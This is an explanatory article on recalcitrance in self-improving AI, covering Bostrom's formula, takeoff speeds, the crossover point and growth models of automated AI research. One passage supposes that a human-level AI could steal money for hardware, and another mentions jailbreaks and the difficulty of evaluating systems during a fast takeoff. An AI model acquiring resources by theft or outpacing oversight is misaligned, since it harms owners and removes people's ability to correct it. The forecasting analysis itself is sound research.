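# Recalcitrance in self-improving AI: will each increment of intelligence get harder or easier?

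## What is recalcitrance, and why does it matter?

Recalcitrance, in AI research, is the effort it takes to make a system a given amount more intelligent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), while trying to work out how quickly AI might improve once AI systems could do AI research themselves. Such a system could help build a better successor, which could then do the same, in a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement. Whether the loop accelerates or slows to a stop depends a good deal on whether each improvement takes more or less effort than the last.

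An early version of the loop already exists. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, AI systems wrote a few percent of approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026, according to company figures collected in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). People still direct much of the work, though by August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March.

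### Good's argument and the gap in it

The idea is much older than Bostrom's book. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than any person could. The new machine could then do the same, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

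Many people have since questioned that "unquestionably", as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky observed in 2013. The weak point in Good's argument is its implicit assumption that each machine can repeat the step that produced it, which Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Even if machine one can design a better machine two, machine two may not be able to improve on itself by as much, or for the same effort. Machine two is a better designer, but it also has a harder task, because it has to design something better than itself. Good did not try to predict how the later rounds would go ("who am I to guess what principles they will devise?").

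The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, called the missing assumption the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers also described a simple way it could fail, in which a 10% gain in one generation leads to only a 5% gain in the next, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine in that series is better than the one that designed it, just as Good expected. Yet even if the series runs forever, its members never get more than about 21% above the starting point, which is too small a gain to be an intelligence explosion.

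### Bostrom's formula

What Good's argument lacks, then, is some account of how the cost of a step compares with the ability to pay for it. Bostrom's formula has a term for each:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In symbols, dI/dt = O/R. Optimization power (O) is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, weighted by quality, so ten good researchers count for more than ten poor ones. This effort can come from the system itself, the team that runs the project, or the rest of the world. Recalcitrance (R) is how much of this effort a given improvement takes.

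Bostrom illustrates this with a jigsaw puzzle. Optimization power is the number of people working on the puzzle and how good they are at jigsaws, and recalcitrance is the work it takes to place one more piece. If four people are working and each piece takes two person-minutes, they place two pieces a minute. If each piece later takes four person-minutes but eight people are working, the pace is still two a minute. Recalcitrance can also rise and then fall. Corners and edges are easy, the middle is slow, and the work gets easier again near the end because few gaps remain.

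The formula is closer to a definition than to a law of nature. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists it as true by definition, and Bostrom called it merely qualitative until someone specifies how to measure intelligence and effort. Recalcitrance is the effort divided by the resulting progress, so no experiment could refute the formula. But people can be wrong about how its two terms will behave as AI improves.

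AI also differs from a jigsaw in its unusual potential for feedback. A better AI can add to the effort that goes into the next one, whereas placing a jigsaw piece does not make the people at the table any cleverer. Plenty of technologies have a little feedback. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05% of their time, and Google's next improvement arrives about 1.0005 times as fast, which is far too small a gain to notice. AI research could be different because AI systems may take over most or all of the work. Chan and colleagues estimate that, at full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would multiply the automated research workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that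 much.

### Slow, moderate and fast takeoff

Bostrom used the formula to ask how long it would take to get from roughly human-level AI to radical superintelligence. He called this transition the takeoff and distinguished three speeds.

- A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries. Governments have time to negotiate treaties, universities can train new kinds of expert, and people can try one approach, watch it fail and try another.
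- A moderate takeoff lasts months or years. People can respond, but they have too little time to build new political or security systems, and must adapt the ones they have.
- A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. The outcome then depends on preparations that people made beforehand.

Bostrom expected recalcitrance to be low around the human level, so he thought a fast or moderate takeoff was more likely than a slow one. His scheme depends on identifying when AI reaches the human level, which may be hard. Chan and colleagues point out that systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before they are superhuman in general, which would give society more time.

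Time matters for catastrophic risk because people find many faults in a technology only after they have started using it. The AI safety textbook by CeSIA, a French safety center, gives the example of jailbreaks, tricks for getting a language model to ignore its safety rules. At present, developers learn of a jailbreak and patch it in the next version. In a fast takeoff, they might need to fix every such flaw before release, because the system could be too powerful to modify safely by the time anyone found one. Safety evaluations would also have less time to be useful. A six-week evaluation is useful if the next model is six months away, but if the next model is three weeks away, the system being tested will already have been helping to design the model after that by the time the evaluators report.

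Ord adds that faster self-improvement would probably speed up the processes that create risk more than those that reduce it, such as safety research, deliberation inside the company and public understanding. It would also make the jumps between releases larger, so society would lose the chance to learn from the harms of moderately powerful systems. The research group Forethought argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that the world would have to make decisions far faster than human institutions can handle, with no room for slow trial and error.

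Speed does more harm in some fields than in others. In computer security, attack and defense could both move at the speed of AI, and AI could accelerate safety research too. Biology looks worse. Chan and colleagues write that AI might help design either a virus or a vaccine quickly, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, ship it and inject it into one person at a time.

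### Compute, efficiency and growth

Much of the effort in AI research consists of computing. Researchers call computing hardware and its use "compute", and an AI company uses its compute mainly for training, experiments and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers to fit data, and a single run can take three months or more. Experiments are trials, often smaller ones, that test whether a new idea works before the company tries it in a full training run. Inference means running a finished model. When AI systems do the research, the compute available for inference determines how many automated researchers can work at once. A company with a fixed stock of chips can do more of one of these only by doing less of another.

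Developers can improve AI with more or better chips, but this usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. They can also improve the software, and a company can put an improved model to work on the next round almost immediately. This is why much of the recent debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI dramatically accelerates AI progress through better algorithms, data and code while the stock of chips stays the same.

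The usual measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches the same test score with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. When the saving applies to inference, the same chips can also run twice as many copies of the model. Ord therefore writes the amount of AI labor as compute multiplied by efficiency, so each software improvement adds optimization power for finding the next one.

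Something that grows 2% a year has a doubling time of about 35 years. Thorstad (2024) calculates in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that intelligence growing at this rate would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, while intelligence that doubled every two years would take 20 years.

The pattern of growth matters more than the starting rate. Linear growth adds the same amount each year. Exponential growth multiplies by the same factor each year, so its doubling time stays constant. In super-exponential growth, the percentage rate keeps rising. In the table, all three start at 1 and double in the first year.

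| Year | Linear (adds 1 each year) | Exponential (doubles each year) | Super-exponential (×2, then ×3, then ×4 ...) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 720 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 39,916,800 |

"Acceleration" can refer to growth in absolute or percentage terms. The exponential column gains more units every year, so it speeds up in absolute terms, but its percentage growth stays at 100% a year. The linear column's percentage growth falls. Thorstad points out that growth rates normally refer to percentages. On that reading, exponential progress is not accelerating, and only the last column is.

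Some super-exponential curves are singular, meaning that they reach infinity at a finite date. If one doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally; the curve is supposed to describe part of the process and then stop applying. For example, a famous 1960 model fitted world population with a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but forecasters now expect the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

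### Harder steps and faster progress

Progress can speed up even if each improvement is harder than the last, as long as effort grows faster than difficulty. This follows from the formula, in which the pace depends on effort divided by difficulty.

Suppose a company runs the equivalent of 100 automated researchers, and that doubling the efficiency of its software takes 1,200 researcher-months. Each doubling lets the same chips run twice as many researchers. Suppose also that each doubling takes 50% more work than the one before. (The example ignores the fact that researchers get in one another's way.)

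| Doubling of efficiency | Researcher-months needed | Researchers at work | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,200 | 100 | 12 |
| Second | 1,800 | 200 | 9 |
| Third | 2,700 | 400 | 6.75 |
| Fourth | 4,050 | 800 | about 5 |

By the fourth doubling, the work required has more than tripled, but it takes less than half as long as the first. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows even though the workforce still doubles every round. If the work exactly doubles, every round takes 12 months. Economists write this dividing line between speeding up and slowing down as r = 1. The example measures recalcitrance per doubling of efficiency, and measuring it per fixed increase would give different figures for the same history.

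In the chip industry, research got harder but progress did not slow. Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, yet the industry kept doubling hardware capacity roughly every two years by using vastly more labor and capital. These had to come from outside, and supplies of engineers and money eventually run short. In a self-improving AI, part of the research effort would come from the improvements themselves. Forecasting the pace of AI research therefore requires knowing both how much harder it is getting and how much research effort each improvement adds.

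## Why did Bostrom expect recalcitrance to be low for machines?

In 2014 there were no good measurements of either, so Bostrom went through the possible routes to superintelligence and asked how hard further progress would be on each. He cared most about the stretch after a system reaches roughly human level. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, he called it "a very unsafe assumption" that this stretch must be harder than everything before it because it starts from a higher point. The climb to human level may be slow because of obstacles that only have to be overcome once.

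### Improving people and organizations

Bostrom thought recalcitrance was already mostly high on the routes that do not involve intelligent machines. Nutrition is the clearest case. Severe iodine deficiency can lower a child's IQ by about 12.5 points, and iodized salt prevents it cheaply. But people who already eat well only gain weight if they eat more, and all but the poorest countries have largely dealt with the worst deficiencies.

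Raising human intelligence with drugs or genetics might get easier before it gets harder. Few researchers have seriously tried to enhance healthy brains, so smart drugs may still offer some easy gains. Genetic enhancement is very hard as long as selective breeding is the only method. It would become much easier if parents could choose among embryos using genetic tests, then harder again once they had used the best existing gene variants. Even while it was easy, genetic enhancement could not produce a fast takeoff, because the children would have to grow up. Brain implants look very difficult at first. If they ever worked well, most of the intelligence would end up in the computer, and improving it would be about as hard as improving an AI.

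People already put vast effort into improving organizations, and Bostrom estimated that this raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. Some of that effort only prevents decline, since an efficient organization soon becomes ill-suited to new circumstances. The internet was improving faster, but he expected further improvements to get harder too, once people had made the easy inventions, such as search engines and email.

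### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a human brain in fine detail and running a working model of it on a computer. The first emulation would be hard to build. It might take hundreds of scanning machines and software that could turn the images into a model.

After that, Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall sharply. Programmers could add neurons to one region and see what happened, with no skull to limit the size of the brain. If scanning had been the main obstacle and computing power was plentiful, they might not yet have made the code efficient, which would leave some easy ways to speed it up. They could also scan people with other talents. Employers would have a lot to learn about managing workers whom they could copy, reset and run at different speeds.

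Recalcitrance would eventually rise again as programmers ran out of obvious inefficiencies to remove and promising variations to try. Scanning more brains would soon add little, and one brain might even be enough, because each copy could train in a different field. Laws that restricted copying or set a minimum wage for emulations could also slow progress, though Bostrom thought competition might just as easily lead to policies that sped it up.

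### Why AI might suddenly get easier to improve

The argument about emulation depends on the work changing from scanning brains to editing software. AI research involves software both before and after AI reaches human level, so Bostrom needed other reasons to expect recalcitrance to drop. He looked for them in algorithms, the system's knowledge and hardware.

For algorithms, Bostrom imagined that programmers might lack only one key insight. Once someone found it, the AI could jump from below human level to far above it. He also described an AI with two parts, one that uses specialized tricks and one that reasons generally, where the system always uses the better answer. As long as the general reasoner is the worse of the two, programmers can improve it a great deal without changing the system's performance. Once it overtakes the specialized part, the same effort suddenly produces visible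 gains.

People may also overestimate how much humans differ in intelligence. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's point that a "village idiot" and Einstein are almost at the same place on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, though we tend to put them at opposite ends. An AI could spend decades getting past the mouse and the chimpanzee, looking stupid the whole time, and then go from village idiot to beyond Einstein in about a month.

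A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objects that only the missing insight would make progress easier, and that in the other two cases progress was always easier than it looked. The commenter also argues that one insight rarely makes so much difference, and that the same argument could apply to any research project. This weakens the case for a real drop in recalcitrance, but anyone who had to respond to the AI would face a sudden jump either way.

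The other possible sources of a drop are overhangs, which are useful resources that already exist when an AI becomes able to exploit them. Human writing is one example. Bostrom started from TextRunner, a research system that extracted facts from 500 million web pages without really understanding them. He imagined a descendant that read just as fast but understood as much as a ten-year-old. It might be roughly human-level overall, because it would think quickly but know little. Within a few weeks it could read the Library of Congress, and it would then know far more than any person, without any improvement to its algorithms.

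There could also be a hardware overhang if enough chips already existed to run vast numbers of copies of the first human-level program. Doubling the spending on computers would double the number of copies. Bostrom estimated that if the program ran on a single PC, a million dollars would multiply its computing power by thousands, and custom chips might add another factor of ten or a hundred. He thought an overhang of ready-made algorithms was less likely, but suggested neural networks as a possible precedent. Researchers had shelved them because they took too much computing power to work well, then revived them when graphics chips made that power affordable. By the time he wrote, they were winning contests.

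### Would an earlier AI have used up the overhangs?

These examples assume that an AI reaches human level before making its easiest gains. In another comment on *Superintelligence 6*, a reader questions this assumption. The reader argues that a machine that reads very fast would probably have read most of the internet while learning to read, and that its developers would already have bought more hardware if it was cheap and helpful. Language models fit the first point, because developers train them on huge amounts of internet text from the start.

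One reply in the same discussion is that a weaker AI might be unable to use these resources at all. But that doesn't explain why the ability to use them would appear suddenly, which is the point in dispute. Another reply is that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more hardware. That would make a big difference to a small team with little funding, but much less to a project with a government's budget.

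Bostrom warned that the first human-level AI might need expensive supercomputers, and that nobody could cheaply build more of them. Today's developers use enormous numbers of chips, but part of the hardware overhang remains because the chips used for months to train a model can then run many copies of it.

An AI can use up an overhang, such as a library it hasn't read, only once. The case for sustained rapid growth therefore has to rest mainly on optimization power, as a commenter on *Superintelligence 6* concluded. Still, a single large gain could matter a great deal if it made the system good enough to take over its own improvement.

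### The crossover

Bostrom called this point the crossover. Beyond it, the system's own work contributes more to its improvement than the work of everyone else combined:

O(system) > O(project) + O(rest of the world)

Before the crossover, people supply most of the effort to improve the system. Bostrom expected that effort to grow, because an AI that had just reached human level would attract researchers and money. After the crossover, any gain in the system's ability proportionally increases the effort going into the next gain. A fast takeoff could then happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately.

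However, more money does not always bring faster progress. *Superintelligence 6* compares public funding for renewable energy, which rose steeply around 1980 after an oil crisis, with several measures of how the technologies improved. Funding and improvement had surprisingly little relationship, and some of the progress curves were almost straight. This is only one field, and research can take years to produce results, but it is a reason to doubt that a rush of investment would speed up progress much by itself.

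Reaching the crossover would also be hard. *Superintelligence 6* suggests that to get close, Google would have to drive its employees around, organize their meals and thoughts, and then improve all these services together, rather than just make searches faster. The economist Robin Hanson has long doubted that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. Bostrom's precedent for such a concentration of talent was the Manhattan Project, which brought a large share of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos. But that was a wartime government program, and it did not have to produce its own physicists.

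### Would the crossover be sudden?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks the world would change a great deal before any such point. Christiano (2018) argues in *Takeoff speeds* that it is usually easier to work out how to do a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, someone will probably manage the worse version first. So an AI that is fairly good at improving AI should come before one that is very good at it, and the fairly good one will already have sped up research and transformed the economy. The very good one would then have to compete with a world already full of capable AI.

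Christiano calls this a slow takeoff. He expects the world economy to double over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. Even a four-year doubling would be far faster than today's growth.

The main counterargument is that general intelligence might have a threshold. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* quotes a passage noting that humans and chimpanzees share 95% of their DNA, yet human abilities were a sharp break from what came before. A machine might also become far more powerful "once the last gear is added", in which case the slightly worse version might be of little use. This is possible, but evolution was not selecting for scientific ability when it produced chimpanzees, whereas AI companies constantly look for systems that are a little more useful than the last.

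So far, the handover of research to AI has passed through intermediate stages, as Christiano would expect. At Anthropic, AI systems have taken over part of the research work within months, rather than all of it at once. That is fairly quick, but it is gradual in the sense that matters to his argument because there are stages in between.

Bostrom had allowed for this in an endnote to the chapter, where he says that a system might outperform its human researchers at more and more tasks over an interval, with no sharply defined crossover. Bostrom (2026) goes a little further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, writing that there may be no specific moment of launch but "a more continuous and distributed process" of advances and deployments. He uses a single launch date in the paper as a simplification. The remark is about how superintelligence arrives, so he is not withdrawing his view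 that recalcitrance could be low.

### Bostrom's numerical illustration

To show how strong the feedback could be, Bostrom worked through two scenarios. In one, recalcitrance is a constant, k, and the system receives no outside help. It devotes all its intelligence to improving itself, so its optimization power equals its intelligence, I:

dI/dt = I/k, which gives I = Ae^(t/k)

Here A is the starting level, and the growth is exponential.

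In the other scenario, people apply a constant amount of effort, c, and this doubles the system's capacity every 18 months. Bostrom chose this rate to match, roughly, the historical pace of Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power per dollar) combined with software progress. If the same effort keeps producing larger absolute gains, then recalcitrance must be falling. Specifically, it falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so R = 1/I and dI/dt = cI. When the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes:

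dI/dt = (c + I)I

The crossover comes when I = c, because the system then supplies half of the total effort. The equation gives the following times from that point.

| Capacity compared with the crossover | Months after the crossover | Months since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 times | 12.2 | 4.7 |
| 8 times | 14.9 | 2.7 |
| 16 times | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 times | just under 18 | about 1.5 |
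| Infinite | 18 | less than a day or so more |

The curve reaches infinity only if both assumptions hold. If the system improves itself but recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. Growth is also exponential, with the original 18-month doubling, if recalcitrance falls in this way but the only effort is a constant one from outside. Bostrom wrote that a real system would stop following the curve near the physical limits of information processing, if not sooner.

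The falling recalcitrance comes entirely from the 18-month doubling, and Thorstad disputes that. According to *Summary*, a digest of his paper, he argues that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising.

Treating the effort as constant is also a problem, because the chip industry's investment and workforce grew throughout. Bostrom conceded this in an endnote, but thought that an 18-month doubling per unit of input was more plausible once software was included. Even with this growth in effort, the effort per unit of added capacity fell enormously, because the eighteen-fold rise in chip research effort that Thorstad cites came with about twenty doublings of capacity. Thorstad's more serious objection is that chips with a million times the capacity have not obviously made computers a million times more intelligent.

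### Did Bostrom overlook rising recalcitrance?

Bostrom writes near the start of the chapter that people often make the easiest improvements first, which leads to "diminishing returns (increasing recalcitrance)". He expects recalcitrance to rise in the later stages of brain emulation, and he says that a fast takeoff could happen even if recalcitrance rose moderately. Benthall (2015) is therefore wrong to say, in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, that Bostrom "does not mention the possibility of recalcitrance increasing in intelligence".

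Benthall's mathematical argument is stronger. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, growth becomes linear and there is no explosion. Neither of Bostrom's numerical scenarios includes rising recalcitrance, and he never says how large a "moderate" increase could be before it cancelled the feedback. He admitted that the shape of the curve was "not yet well characterized", so he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

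## When does self-improvement speed up, and when does it fizzle out?

Bostrom's formula can show how far recalcitrance could rise without ending the feedback, but only given assumptions about how effort and recalcitrance change as the system improves. The simplest assumption about effort is that it is proportional to intelligence, so a system that is twice as intelligent puts twice as much effort into improving itself.

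### From an exponential to a straight line

Suppose a system starts with 100 points of intelligence, supplies one unit of effort per point each year, and gets no outside help. If recalcitrance stays at 2, every new point takes two units of effort, so the system gains 50 points in the first year. It then has 150 points and gains 75 in the second year. It grows by 50% every year, which is Bostrom's exponential case.

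In Benthall's model, recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence. For example, it might start at 2 again and rise by 1 for every 100 points of intelligence the system gains.

| Year | Constant recalcitrance: intelligence | Gain over the next year | Rising recalcitrance: intelligence | Recalcitrance | Gain over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 50 |
| 1 | 150 | 75 | 150 | 2.5 | 60 |
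| 2 | 225 | 113 | 210 | 3.1 | 68 |
| 3 | 338 | 169 | 278 | 3.8 | 74 |
| 5 | 759 | 380 | 429 | 5.3 | 81 |
| 10 | 5,767 | 2,883 | 855 | 9.6 | 90 |

With rising recalcitrance, the yearly gain approaches 100 points but never reaches it. This limit is the slope of the effort line divided by the slope of the recalcitrance line, because the starting values matter less as intelligence grows. Growth therefore becomes almost linear.

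When effort equals intelligence, as it does here, the percentage growth rate is 1 divided by recalcitrance. It is 50% when recalcitrance is 2 and about 10% when recalcitrance is 9.6. So percentage growth speeds up only if recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance rises without limit, even slowly, growth is slower than exponential. Thorstad argues against Bostrom that increasing recalcitrance would not give even exponential growth on Bostrom's own model.

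But slower than exponential can still be fast. If recalcitrance rose only with the square root of intelligence, the yearly gains would grow forever and intelligence would rise with the square of time. Bostrom also expected outside effort to grow, which these examples leave out. He described his equations as "intended for illustration only", as MIRI's *Davis on AI capability and motivation* points out in reply to a critical review of his book. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI safety.)

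### The research equation

Nobody has an agreed way to count points of intelligence, and a system that is twice as intelligent might do more or less than twice as much useful research. Much of the recent work on self-improvement therefore borrows an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology. For AI, it is the quality of the software, which researchers usually measure by its efficiency. dA/dt is the speed at which A is rising.
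- L is labor, the amount of research work going on at one time.
- δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher.
- λ (lambda) is how much extra simultaneous work adds to the pace. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or have trouble coordinating. Economists call this the stepping-on-toes effect.
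- β (beta) is how quickly proportional gains get harder, which economists call fishing out. If β is 0, every doubling of A takes the same amount of work. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 41% more work than the last, and if β is 1, it takes twice as much.

Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers and any β above 0, this rate falls as A rises, so the workforce has to grow to keep it steady. If the workforce grows by 4% a year, then in the long run technology grows by 4% multiplied by λ/β each year. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. When r is 0.5, technology grows by 2% a year, and when r is 2, it grows by 8%. If research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

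For most technologies, the extra researchers have to come from outside. Over the long run, though, technology did help produce more people, who then had more ideas. Ord describes work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. A model with this feedback produces super-exponential growth, even though each idea may be harder to find than the last. The feedback later weakened because people in richer countries chose to have fewer children.

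### When AI supplies the labor

Software can turn better technology into more researchers much more directly. Suppose AI does all the research and the stock of chips is fixed. Labor is then compute (C) multiplied by efficiency:

L = C × A

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff used the same idea in 1985 to model AI labor speeding up Moore's law. Putting C × A in place of L gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

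growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Since δ and C are fixed, only the last term can change. If λ is greater than β, or equivalently r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls. If they are equal, growth is exponential.

Each doubling of efficiency doubles the workforce, which multiplies the pace of research by 2^λ, but it also multiplies the work needed for the next doubling by 2^β. The next doubling therefore takes 2^β / 2^λ times as long as the last. For the imaginary company where each doubling took 50% more work than the one before, λ was 1 and β was about 0.58, so r was about 1.7 and each doubling took three-quarters as long as the previous one. When each doubling took three times as much work as the one before, r was about 0.63 and the doublings took longer and longer.

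Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. This is different from the returns to research effort, though both have a threshold of 1. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns to research effort are 2, while Ord's exponent is 1.25.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* calls the outcome above the threshold "foom" and the one below it "fizzle", terms from the researcher Ajeya Cotra. Progress can fizzle even though the equation assumes that AI does all the research, so full automation does not guarantee an explosion.

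The substitution also assumes that useful labor rises in exact proportion to A, an assumption that Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) relax in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage rise in one quantity that follows from a 1% rise in another. Better algorithms affect the pace of further research directly, because earlier discoveries change how hard the next ones are, and indirectly, by making AI systems more capable and therefore more useful for research.

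The strength of the indirect route is the product of the elasticities along it. Suppose that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and 1% more capable AI speeds up algorithm research by 0.5%. The indirect route's strength is then 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the direct route has a strength of 0.3 (meaning β is 0.7), the total is 0.7. Progress accelerates only if the total is above 1, so this process fizzles out. If 1% more capable AI sped up research by 1% instead of 0.5%, the indirect route would rise to 0.8 and the total to 1.1, and progress would accelerate.

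Because the elasticities multiply, a single low one weakens the whole loop. They can also change as AI improves, so Cunningham and colleagues allow for growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then stops accelerating.

### Easier steps and harder percentages

In the research equation, L^λ is the effective research effort, where the exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. Dividing this effort by dA/dt gives Bostrom's recalcitrance, which is proportional to A^(β−1).

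If β is between 0 and 1, the exponent is negative, so recalcitrance falls as A rises. Each additional point takes less effort than the last, but raising A by a given percentage takes more effort as A grows. Suppose β is 0.5 and one more point takes 10 units of effort when A is 100.

| Level of A | Cost of one more point | Points in a 1% gain | Cost of a 1% gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
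| 400 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 1,600 | 2.5 | 16 | 40 |

Research appears to be getting easier if you measure progress in points and harder if you measure it in percentages, even though both measures use the same data from this table.

Much of the disagreement between Bostrom and Thorstad about chips arises because Bostrom meant the effort per unit of capacity and Thorstad meant the effort per doubling. The eighteen-fold rise in effort over about twenty doublings implies a β of roughly 0.2 if λ is 1, and at that value both are right. The chip data do count against Bostrom's numerical scenario, in which recalcitrance is 1/I, because that requires β to be exactly 0, so that doublings never get harder.

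People also misunderstand each other about whose research effort they mean. Thorstad argues that fishing out is a feature of problems rather than of researchers, so employing AI researchers would not get rid of it. He adds that diminishing research productivity is a claim about what fixed inputs produce, not about the inputs AI could supply. In the equation, that is a claim about β. Even if it is true, it doesn't settle whether progress speeds up, which also depends on λ and on how fast the workforce grows. Thorstad warns that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large over many rounds of self-improvement. But the workforce also compounds over those rounds, so the outcome depends on which compounds faster. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models both effects together.

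The cases so far all fit on one scale. The table below assumes that λ is 1 and that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

| Recalcitrance per point | β | r | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/A (Bostrom's second scenario) | 0 | No finite value | Super-exponential |
| Falls as 1/√A | 0.5 | 2 | Super-exponential |
| Constant | 1 | 1 | Exponential |
| Rises as √A | 1.5 | 0.67 | With the square of time |
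| Rises as A (Benthall's model, in the long run) | 2 | 0.5 | Straight line |
| Rises as A² | 3 | 0.33 | Slower than a straight line |

When λ is 1, the threshold is constant recalcitrance. If λ is below 1, recalcitrance has to fall for progress to accelerate, because some of the extra labor is wasted. If λ is above 1, progress can accelerate even if recalcitrance rises a little. For instance, when λ is 1.4, progress accelerates as long as recalcitrance rises more slowly than A^0.4.

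### Seventeen months to a tenfold speed-up

Chan and colleagues use the equation to work out how fast progress could accelerate after full automation. They set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, the averages of other researchers' central estimates for three subfields of AI research. This makes r about 1.39. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

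After each doubling, the workforce is twice as large, and with a λ of 1.40, research goes 2.64 times as fast. The next doubling takes 2.01 times as much work, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before (2.01 / 2.64 ≈ 0.76).

The table compares this with a case where r is 0.8. β and the first doubling are the same, but λ is only about 0.81, so each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

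| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards | r = 1.39: months taken | Total months | r = 0.8: months taken | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 times | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 4 times | 3.4 | 7.9 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| 3rd | 8 times | 2.6 | 10.5 | 6.0 | 15.6 |
| 5th | 32 times | 1.5 | 14.0 | 7.9 | 30.4 |
| 7th | 128 times | 0.9 | 16.0 | 10.4 | 49.8 |
| 9th | 512 times | 0.5 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 75.6 |

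When r is 1.39, the pace of progress reaches ten times its starting level after about eight and a half doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which would take 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. If the pattern continued, infinitely many further doublings would fit into the next two months, so the model must fail by around then.

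The total time is proportional to the length of the first doubling. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a doubling time of about six months, and starting with that figure would make the total a third longer.

### The odd value of lambda

A λ of 1.40 is strange. Economists normally assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A value above 1 means that the help they give each other outweighs this duplication, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. That could happen if, for instance, they share tools and results. The high value could also come from poor data, since research labor is estimated from the number of authors on published papers.

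Lowering λ changes the example a lot. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, then r is just below 1, the acceleration disappears, and nine doublings take about 42 months. But lowering λ alone may be wrong, because when effort has grown steadily, we can estimate the ratio of λ to β from past growth rates much better than we can estimate either number. Keeping r at 1.39 with a λ of 1 requires a β of about 0.72. Progress then still becomes ten times faster, but reaching that speed takes about 23 months.

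So r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. How much the doubling time changes from one doubling to the next depends on the difference between λ and β, which can vary considerably between fields with the same r.

### Progress below the threshold

An r of 0.8 is plausible, since Epoch AI's central estimate for a leading chess program is 0.83. In the table, progress at this value keeps slowing down, and by the end of the ninth doubling the percentage growth rate is less than a third of what it was at the start. But efficiency has risen 512-fold by then, in a little over six years, and would go on rising roughly with the fifth power of time. "Fizzle" is a misleading word for this process, which could still change the world. In Chalmers's series of shrinking gains, by contrast, the machines never get more than 21% above the starting point.

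Both columns begin at today's pace, but there could be a large jump at the start. Forethought expects that soon after full automation, a company could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Chan and colleagues estimate that if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's do, one developer's chips could support the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands.

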